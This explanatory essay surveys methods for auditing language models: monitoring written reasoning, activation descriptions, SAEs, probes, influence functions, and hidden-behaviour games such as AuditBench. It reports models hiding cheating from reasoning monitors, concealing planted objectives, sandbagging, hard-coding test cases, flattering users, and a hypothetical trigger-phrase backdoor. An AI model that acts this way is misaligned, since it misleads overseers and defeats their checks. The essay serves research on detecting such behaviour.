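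In another test, from 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answers changed. If a mistake in an early step changes the answer, the model is using the written reasoning. How much the answers changed varied widely from task to task. This kind of experiment gives evidence on the third rung, because the researcher intervenes on text that is part of the computation. Only reading the text gives evidence on the first rung, because the words are outputs like any others.

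*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be worth monitoring even when it is incomplete. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it produces a token. Writing lets it store an intermediate result and continue from there. On a hard enough task, it therefore has to write down some of its reasoning, and a monitor may catch a plan to cheat even if the text omits much else.

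They also called this opportunity fragile. Future models might do their long reasoning in activations instead of words, and training might teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning. There was already evidence for the second worry. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning is less useful for detecting what it is doing. When a model is less monitorable, finding nothing suspicious in its reasoning is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

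### Putting activations into words

If a model doesn't write something down, another model may be able to describe it from the activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues use the term "activation oracle" for a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The training uses questions with known answers, for example about a hidden instruction in the text that produced the activations. Researchers can catch wrong answers by asking more questions of this kind, but they have no answer key for the questions that matter most, such as whether a model has a secret goal. An oracle may answer those just as fluently. A useful control is to ask the same question with activations from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, the oracle is basing it on the question rather than the activations.

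Natural-language autoencoders don't need an answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

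FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Before this training, both copies practise on summaries of text that Claude has written, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. The finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

A text scores well if it helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. In an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* started one autoencoder on false descriptions written by Claude. After training, it scored 0.68, while one started on honest descriptions scored 0.70. Yet a judge model rated 99.3 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims about the text implausible. The honest start led to a larger share of plausible claims, but that share also fell during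 training, from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

A likely reason is that a few true words carry most of the information. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder first trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which covers that word, still scored 0.67. Training did remove some pointless additions. When the researchers appended a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description, it disappeared within 100 training steps. The experiment used one small model and less data than Anthropic used. For Anthropic's autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* cites plausibility rates of 64 per cent for claims about themes and 24 per cent for claims about details, with a reconstruction score of only 0.61. The score therefore doesn't show which descriptions to believe.

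Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain false statements, and they check the descriptions against other evidence. A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself. To test claims about what the model is planning, they edit the description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. In the couplet about the carrot, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". With a strong enough change, Opus 4.6 usually stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time. This is evidence that the altered direction plays a causal role, but it doesn't verify every sentence in the description.

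Another check involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A description that leads to such a discovery is useful even if some of its details are false.

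It is harder to check whether a model secretly believes that it is being tested, because nobody can observe the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often after the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. A good measure should produce this pattern, but so could a verbaliser that detects the style of a test when the model itself has not concluded that it is being tested.

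### Words the model is ready to say

The J-lens produces single words instead of paragraphs, and it uses a fixed formula where an autoencoder has a second model that could make things up. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would change the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for all the words in the vocabulary are then

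W J h,

where h is the activation and W is the model's own output matrix. The averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt. The highest scores go to words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied, the lens gave "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

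Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that combine a few such word directions the J-space. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations but seems to matter disproportionately. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice by swapping one concept for another. They split each concept's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part. The inside part should have some advantage, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words.

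Experiments on reasoning are better evidence, because the swapped word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might first find "France" and then "Paris". Neel Nanda considers a rival explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues: perhaps the model combines a general sense of Frenchness with "capital city" and never represents the country as a separate step. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well in the same layers. In the middle layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate word worked much better than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. Nanda's team replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some prompts the two swaps did work about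 equally well.

A swap can therefore expose a wrong reading if it fails to change the answer as predicted. Swaps are less reliable when the outcome is a long piece of writing. Suppressing the direction for "test" may only stop the model from writing "test", which changes everything it writes afterwards. Nanda expects the lens to give many false positives and to miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token. He thinks it is better at suggesting hypotheses than confirming them, and sees it as a backup for monitoring written reasoning, a method he doesn't expect to work forever.

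When combined with swaps, the J-lens reaches the third rung and supplies some of what the fourth rung requires, because it can find the values at intermediate steps. Nanda points out that it finds variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

### Which examples taught the model

The faulty translations behind the Russian answers were a cause that lay in the training data, where no description of activations could have confirmed it. The direct way to test whether a training example caused a behaviour is to remove the example and train the model again. Since nobody can do this for billions of examples, influence functions estimate the result:

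change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here n is the number of training examples and z is the one to remove. Each ∇ℓ shows how the loss on one example would change if the weights moved slightly, and H measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. A positive result means removing z would make the model worse on the test example.

A model with a single weight shows how the estimate can get the direction of a change right but understate its size. Suppose training fits one number to the data 2, 4 and 9 by minimising half the squared distance, which gives their average, 5. Without the 9, the average would be 3, a change of −2. The formula for the change in the weight is (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z). With n = 3, H = 1 and a gradient of 5 − 9 = −4, it gives −1.33. The estimated change is too small because one example in three is a large share of the data. With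 thousands of examples, the error would be negligible.

Neural networks cause worse problems, because their loss has no single lowest point to which training reliably returns. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that they were often poor for deeper networks. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues proposed that this is because the estimates better predict what happens if training continues from the finished network without the example, while staying close to where it was, than what would have happened if the model had never seen the example.

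Retraining is a noisy check, because two runs on the same data differ if they start from different random weights. Researchers therefore train many copies on random subsets of the data, use the influence estimates to predict how the copies will differ, and compare the predictions with the results. This is practical only for small models. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated influences for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the most influential passages for larger models tended to share a theme with the output instead of particular words, but it was not feasible to check the estimates by retraining a model of that size for each passage.

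When retraining confirms an estimate, it shows that a piece of training data caused the behaviour. This finding explains behaviour on the first rung of the ladder, but it does not identify any internal part or algorithm.

### When each ability appeared

Developmental interpretability is the study of when a network's internal structure changes during training. Nanda and colleagues studied this by tracking the trigonometric mechanism before test performance improved, but they already knew which mechanism to look for. Some researchers look for a sign of change that doesn't require knowing the mechanism in advance.

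One candidate, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how much freedom the weights have to move without raising the loss. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε it shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

For a single weight w with loss w², λ is 1/2, and for the flatter loss w⁴ it is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the allowed range of w 100 times in the first case and only 10 times in the second. A lower λ means more settings of the weights do equally well, which suggests a simpler solution. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used changes in λ to divide the training of a small transformer into stages. The stages matched the model's progression from learning pairs of words to learning longer phrases and then forming induction heads.

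The coefficient can show that something changed, but not what. Timing alone is also weak evidence of a cause, because many things change at once during training. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form at about the same time as language models suddenly improve at using earlier text. When they altered the architecture so that these heads could form more easily, the improvement shifted to match. Angelica Chen and colleagues intervened on training more directly in 2023. BERT develops attention heads that follow grammatical relations shortly before it improves on tests of grammar. When the researchers added a penalty that kept this pattern from forming, the grammatical abilities did not develop properly, so the pattern was necessary under those training conditions. Suppressing it only briefly, however, improved the final model.

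Such experiments reach the third rung, but they show what a network needed in order to learn. The finished network may no longer depend on a structure that helped it learn, just as training eventually removed the memorised answers from Nanda and colleagues' network.

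## Experiments that compare the methods on one task

A test of a single method can show that it works, but not whether an easier method would have worked as well. Since 2025, several groups have tested internal and external methods on the same task and scored the results. Some tasks involve detecting or changing a concept that the researchers name in advance. In others, an investigator has to find something that researchers have trained a model to hide.

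### Detecting a known concept

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. If an SAE splits activations into the concepts a model uses, a detector that relies on a few of those concepts should be less likely to depend on coincidental patterns in the training data. But linear probes trained directly on the activations did better and needed little compute. Because of this result and others, the team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on SAEs.

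Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those features alone. They compared these probes with five ordinary kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

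Someone with several methods would try them all on validation data and keep the best, so the researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the other five methods improved the final test score. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding a method can lower performance because validation scores are noisy, so a worse method sometimes scores highest by chance.

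SAE probes had seemed more promising for difficult data, where a few meaningful features might keep a probe from learning noise. The researchers tried training sets with as few as two examples, classes as unequal as 5 to 95 per cent, and up to half the labels wrong. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English prompts, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase, so it was closer to a feature for the English words than one for living rooms.

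An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used a single dataset and combined each feature's activations over the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they also used the whole prompt, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt too. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, results repeatedly looked promising for SAEs until the researchers found a stronger baseline.

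Ordinary probes could also reveal faults in a dataset, which had seemed to be an advantage of readable SAE features. One SAE feature separated human from AI-written text fairly well but was mostly active on punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation, which would have revealed the same problem. In a set of sentences labelled for grammar, both methods picked out sentences with wrong labels, although the SAE feature was clearly better at classifying those sentences correctly.

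### What a failed detector says about features

In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, Samuel Marks of Anthropic argued that such experiments don't test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Even a perfect SAE might give no advantage, because a detector that uses a few sensible concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses all the activations. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that they would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a large gap suggests the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

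Another participant pointed out that the model's own concept may only roughly match what people mean by harmful intent. An SAE that found the model's concept would then do worse at predicting people's labels, although it described the model more accurately. A fairer test would be to predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

These objections don't change the practical result that someone who wants to detect harmful prompts and has labelled examples should start with a linear probe. They do limit what the result implies about the features themselves, because the tasks measure agreement with human labels, while supporting a claim about an algorithm requires knowing which values the model computes.

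*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence against the features, using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variation. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well even when most of its features are wrong, although real activations may differ from the artificial ones.

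### Detecting is not steering

Steering a model means changing its activations to make a concept appear in its output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A concept might be the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, a language model wrote examples with and without it, and 144 of these served as training data. The detection test also included misleading texts that used a related word in another sense, as a text about the card game bridge would.

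For steering, another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The total was the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

counted as zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5. An answer that talks fluently about the bridge but ignores the question scores nothing.

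| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
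| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference of means, about the simplest internal method, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It was among the best detectors, and it steered better than the SAE features, though prompting steered far better than either. The SAE's poor detection score was mostly due to its labels. When the researchers ignored the labels and used the training examples to choose a feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917.

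The classifier in the word-count row only counts the words in a text and uses no data from the model, yet it scored within 0.03 of the best detector. A high score on this test is therefore almost no evidence about what goes on inside Gemma.

Good detection also does not imply good control. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any other method but could hardly steer the model. One likely reason is that a probe may rely on activations that carry no information about the concept but help to cancel noise. Suppose one activation holds the concept plus noise, and a second holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. Steering along the probe's direction would then raise the first activation but also lower the second, which the concept itself never does.

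Comparing steering with prompting is a little unfair to steering, since developers train these models to follow instructions. It is still the right comparison for someone who only wants text about bridges. But successful steering is at least evidence that a particular direction can affect the output, which prompting does not test because a prompt works through the whole model.

### A partial reversal

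More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that SAE features can steer much better than this. They suspected that the standard labels, which language models write, were at fault, so they replaced them with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched each tag to the feature whose activity on the posts best predicted it, discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the best 50 matches.

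On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Randomly chosen features with the standard labels performed about as badly as before. Simpler labels may have made the test easier, since prompting scores rose too, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between prompting and SAE steering mostly closed on the concept rating. The method also worked on a layer and four forums that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to tune it.

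The result corrects the claim that SAE features can't steer, but the new test is more favourable to SAEs because the researchers started with thousands of features and kept the pairs that matched best. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no good feature for it. Once labelled examples are available, simpler methods can use them too. The main advantage of SAEs is that nobody has to name a concept in advance, which matters more for finding unforeseen problems than for detecting known ones.

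### Keeping a secret

Researchers can test that advantage by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. An early experiment, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), used models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. The logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to an earlier layer, showed the secret word "smile" as a likely prediction around layers 30 to 37.

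Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, then compared internal and black-box methods on three kinds of model:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold".
- One obeys an extra instruction hidden in the prompt in an encoded form, such as to answer in Polish, but won't reveal the instruction.
- One answers as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing.

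A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It saw a question and answer, plus the output of one method, and guessed the secret.

The most effective methods were forms of prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. A variant asks the model to write the user's next message, on the theory that it has learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. Both succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Both did badly on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that word in English, though asking for it in another language helped.

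The logit lens and SAEs also improved the auditor's guesses, though by less. In a control, they did not improve guesses when applied to the original model, before it had learned the secret, except for the encoded instruction, which the original could already partly decode. The internal methods had therefore found real traces of the secret. They were less useful when the auditor asked for the secret directly, because a model can refuse without computing the secret, and these methods can only find what is in the activations at the time.

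### Hidden objectives and training data

Finding an unknown objective is harder than guessing a secret of a known kind. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from a flawed reward system and to conceal this. They then had human teams investigate the model without telling them its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected it.

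A result of three out of four is weak evidence about which method deserves the credit, because teams differ in skill and nobody can play the same game twice after learning the answer. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline for the SAE approach in that game. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

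In a separate game in 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked teams to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough. Internal evidence should be most valuable for this kind of problem, because such a model has learned to falsify its outputs.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. It gives Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour has four versions, which makes 56 models. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that describe a fictional model behaving that way. All the models then received further training not to confess, and for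 half of them this training also penalised examples of confession, which made them more secretive.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one other tool at a time. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. With 16 runs for each model and tool, the results depend much less on luck than those of a game with four teams.

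| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

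The three best tools are all black-box methods, but they needed a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without this help, the agent used them badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

The internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker secrecy training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On those that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

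One of the behaviours was scepticism of AI regulation, which some models expressed only when discussing specific laws. On one such model, the agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government helped it choose what to ask about. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles. But it also succeeded in 15 runs with prefilling and 15 with raw-text continuation, both using the helper, so internal evidence was useful but not necessary for finding this behaviour.

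Other models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped with these models. When the helper had the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated people from other companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

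A tool can also produce useful evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. Its SAE features included references to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The ranking therefore partly measures how well the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses each tool, and it could change with a more capable agent.

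### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A behaviour that researchers add in a short burst of extra training may be unusually easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues first trained two of their three kinds of model almost entirely on examples related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations.

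Planted behaviours can also make black-box methods look more effective than they are. In AuditBench, raw-text continuation with a helper succeeded over 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents. Those models had been trained to produce text about that behaviour, so prompting them to continue a text is well suited to revealing it. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. If natural problems are more like those in the hardest models, the experiments give little reason to trust any of the tools, internal or external.

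Nobody knows which models are the better guide. A behaviour that emerges gradually over a long training process may be spread more widely through the activations, which would make it harder to find than a planted one. But the model may not have been specially trained against confessing it, which would make it easier to find. Researchers could avoid this problem by looking for natural faults instead. For example, descriptions of activations in Claude Opus 4.6 led Anthropic's researchers to badly translated training examples. But researchers have no list of natural faults to check their findings against, and one success doesn't show whether searching the data directly would have found the examples as quickly.

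AuditBench also measures success differently from a real audit. It does not penalise the nine other guesses, whereas a developer would have to investigate all ten without knowing whether any was right. A method that gave one well-supported answer could be more useful to a developer than one that gave the right answer among ten.

### Finding a problem and explaining it

These experiments compare how well methods find problems. They are much weaker evidence about which methods correctly describe a learned algorithm, because none of the scores depends on getting the algorithm right. In AuditBench, for instance, an investigator gets full marks for answering "it flatters the user" for all four versions of the flattering model, even though the four may compute their flattery in different ways.

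Prefilling is the clearest case of a method that finds a problem without explaining it. If a model continues "My secret is:" with the right word, the auditor learns the secret but not where the model stores it or how it chooses its hints. The SAE features that pointed towards AI regulation came from inside the model, but the agent used them only as a list of topics, so it also succeeded through a simple clue rather than by understanding a mechanism.

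Testing every pair of inputs was an easier way to find out whether Nanda and colleagues' network could do modular addition than working out how it did so. A method can therefore do worse than the others in every experiment in this section and still be the only way to support a claim about intermediate steps.

Marks describes a classifier that used a person's gender as a shortcut when identifying their occupation. He and his colleagues removed the shortcut by switching off SAE features related to gender, without training examples that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks takes this to mean that the task was easier than it looked, but he thinks switching off features could still be useful when the unwanted concept is not tied to particular words.

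Comparing explanations would require a different kind of score. Researchers could train two models that behave alike on ordinary inputs but use different algorithms, as with Lee and colleagues' neuron that might represent "doctor" or "male". They would then study both models and, before testing, predict how each would respond to new inputs or to a particular internal change. Black-box methods could be used to predict responses to new inputs, but predicting the effect of the internal change would require an account of the intermediate steps, and a wrong account would lead to wrong predictions.

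The table shows what each route can support at its best. The costs are rough comparisons, and the last column gives an example of a large system that researchers have studied using the route, though not necessarily the largest. Access often determines which route people can use, since outside auditors can usually see only a model's outputs before its release.

| Route | Strongest claim it can support | Main source of error | Access needed | Cost | Large system reached |
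|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box evaluation | How often a behaviour occurs on inputs like those tested; that a given algorithm is wrong | Unrepresentative tests; models that recognise a test | Prompts and answers | Low per test, but good tests take expert labour | GPT-6 Astra |
| Reading written reasoning | That a written step affects the answer, if someone edits the step | Omissions | The reasoning text | Low | GPT-6 Astra |
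| Probes | That information is decodable, or that the model uses it if deleting it does specific harm | Shortcuts in the training examples | Activations and labelled examples | Low | Gemini |
| Sparse autoencoders | That a feature affects the output, if someone changes it | Wrong labels; features that depend on the dictionary | Activations | High to train, low to reuse | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Descriptions of activations | That a described direction affects the output, if someone changes it | Invented details | Activations and a trained second model | High to train, low to reuse | Claude Opus 4.6 |
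| Tracing training data | That certain examples caused a behaviour, if someone retrains without them | Poor estimates where retraining is impossible | Training data and weights | Very high | A 52-billion-parameter model, with estimates only |
| Circuits and attribution graphs | That certain parts have a causal role on the prompts tested | Choice of ablation; compensation by other parts; unexplained remainders | Weights and activations | High, mostly skilled labour | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
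| Interchange interventions | That the steps of a proposed algorithm match the network on the swaps tested | Over-flexible maps; rival algorithms nobody tried | Weights, activations and a proposed algorithm | High | Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters |
| Proofs | A guarantee for every input in a stated range | Guarantees too weak to be useful; proving the wrong property | Weights and a formal specification | Very high | One-layer transformers and small image networks |

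## The arguments over which route to pursue

People who accept most of this evidence still disagree about what researchers should do next. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a recent split in mechanistic interpretability between an ambitious camp that hopes for a full explanatory theory of neural networks and a pragmatic camp that mostly wants to intervene in particular cases where that is useful. Sceptics think the whole field gets too much money and attention.

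To compare their arguments, suppose a company has two language models, A and B, that have given the same results on every test so far. A is harmless, but B inserts faults into the code it writes whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase that nobody has thought to test. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave in a similar way when the prompt gave a certain year, but they knew the trigger because they had chosen it.

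### The case for studying mechanisms

The argument for recovering the algorithm has four premises:

1. A model's behaviour on the tested inputs does not settle which algorithm it uses.
2. Some important claims concern inputs that nobody can test.
3. The algorithm determines what the model does on those inputs.
4. Researchers can recover the algorithm accurately enough.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that seeing inside a model could help developers detect deceit and deal with untested inputs. He compares looking for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something through how they answer but is "very obviously unreliable". His example of untested inputs is jailbreaks. A huge number are possible, and developers currently learn of one only when somebody finds it. If they could see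 inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger. Programmers often look for faults by printing a few values as the program runs, which gives them a little information at a time, some of it misleading. A debugger lets them pause the program and inspect it, which may reveal several wrong assumptions they hadn't noticed. Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, also expects understanding to stay useful longer than a fix that works for unknown reasons, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it will fail on a new kind of model.

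The first premise is well supported by the modular-addition network, which changed its method over thousands of passes while giving the same answers to its training pairs. The second premise holds for any model with more possible prompts than anyone could try.

The third premise is true, since B's weights do determine what it does when it reads the phrase. But an account of B's algorithm predicts this behavior only if it includes the part that responds to the phrase. Researchers could correctly describe how B plans a program, chooses variable names and refuses harmful requests, and find all the same mechanisms in A. To tell the models apart, they need either a complete account or a way to show that whatever their account omits can't matter.

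Even a complete account of how B works might not reveal the trigger phrase. Suppose B passes the text through a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and compares the result with a stored number. Researchers who understood this step would know that B has a trigger and could check any given prompt for it, but they could not work out the phrase. Knowing that the trigger exists would still be enough for the company to reject B.

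Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise. Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But by his own figures, Anthropic had far to go. It had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million is at most 3 per cent of the total.

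Gao also admits that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. He sees this as an advantage, because a field with demanding tests can measure its progress. As an example of progress, he notes that the indirect-object circuit of 2022 used two dozen or more attention heads of 64 channels each, while circuits in the weight-sparse models explain behaviours of similar complexity using about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models to be readable. Next, he hopes for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and he accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

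The premise also depends on networks containing implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts it. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that in 2024, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect efforts to interpret what happens inside neural networks ever to yield more than some interesting clues. He hoped instead for AI systems that reach their answers through steps people can interpret.

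### Whether an incomplete account could be enough

A commenter on Gao's essay argues that full understanding is out of reach even for a person with unlimited time for each question, because being sure of any answer would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter once hoped that less rigorous arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of complications such as self-repair.

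Neel Nanda raises the same problem in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), asking whether one would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to rule out deception. In a model with 100 billion weights, understanding all but 0.1 per cent would still leave 100 million weights unexplained, more than enough for a mechanism that recognises one phrase.

One reply to Nanda is to run only the part of the model that people understand. If B's mechanism for detecting the phrase were in the unexplained 0.1 per cent, deleting that part would remove the trigger without anyone having to find it or prove that the part was harmless. But another commenter pointed out that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts they describe, and deleting the rest of a model would ruin it. Another worry was that many rules of thumb, each sensible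 alone, might combine into something nobody foresaw.

The deletion also has to be the same for every prompt. Tigges and colleagues silenced 92.2 per cent of a model's neuron activations with little loss, but they selected the weakest activations separately on each run. If a neuron in B became strongly active when the phrase appeared in the prompt, their procedure would keep it.

### The case from complexity

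In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the fourth premise. They regard large networks as complex systems, in which many weak connections together produce behaviour that is not apparent from the parts. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could reduce an advanced model's behaviour to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. The model's weights take up terabytes, so this would mean compressing it by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, they add, a far simpler model could probably have done the same work. Any short explanation must also leave things out, and it tends to omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. B's phrase is such a case,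 so a good summary of how B writes code would be accurate about nearly every prompt and still miss the sabotage.

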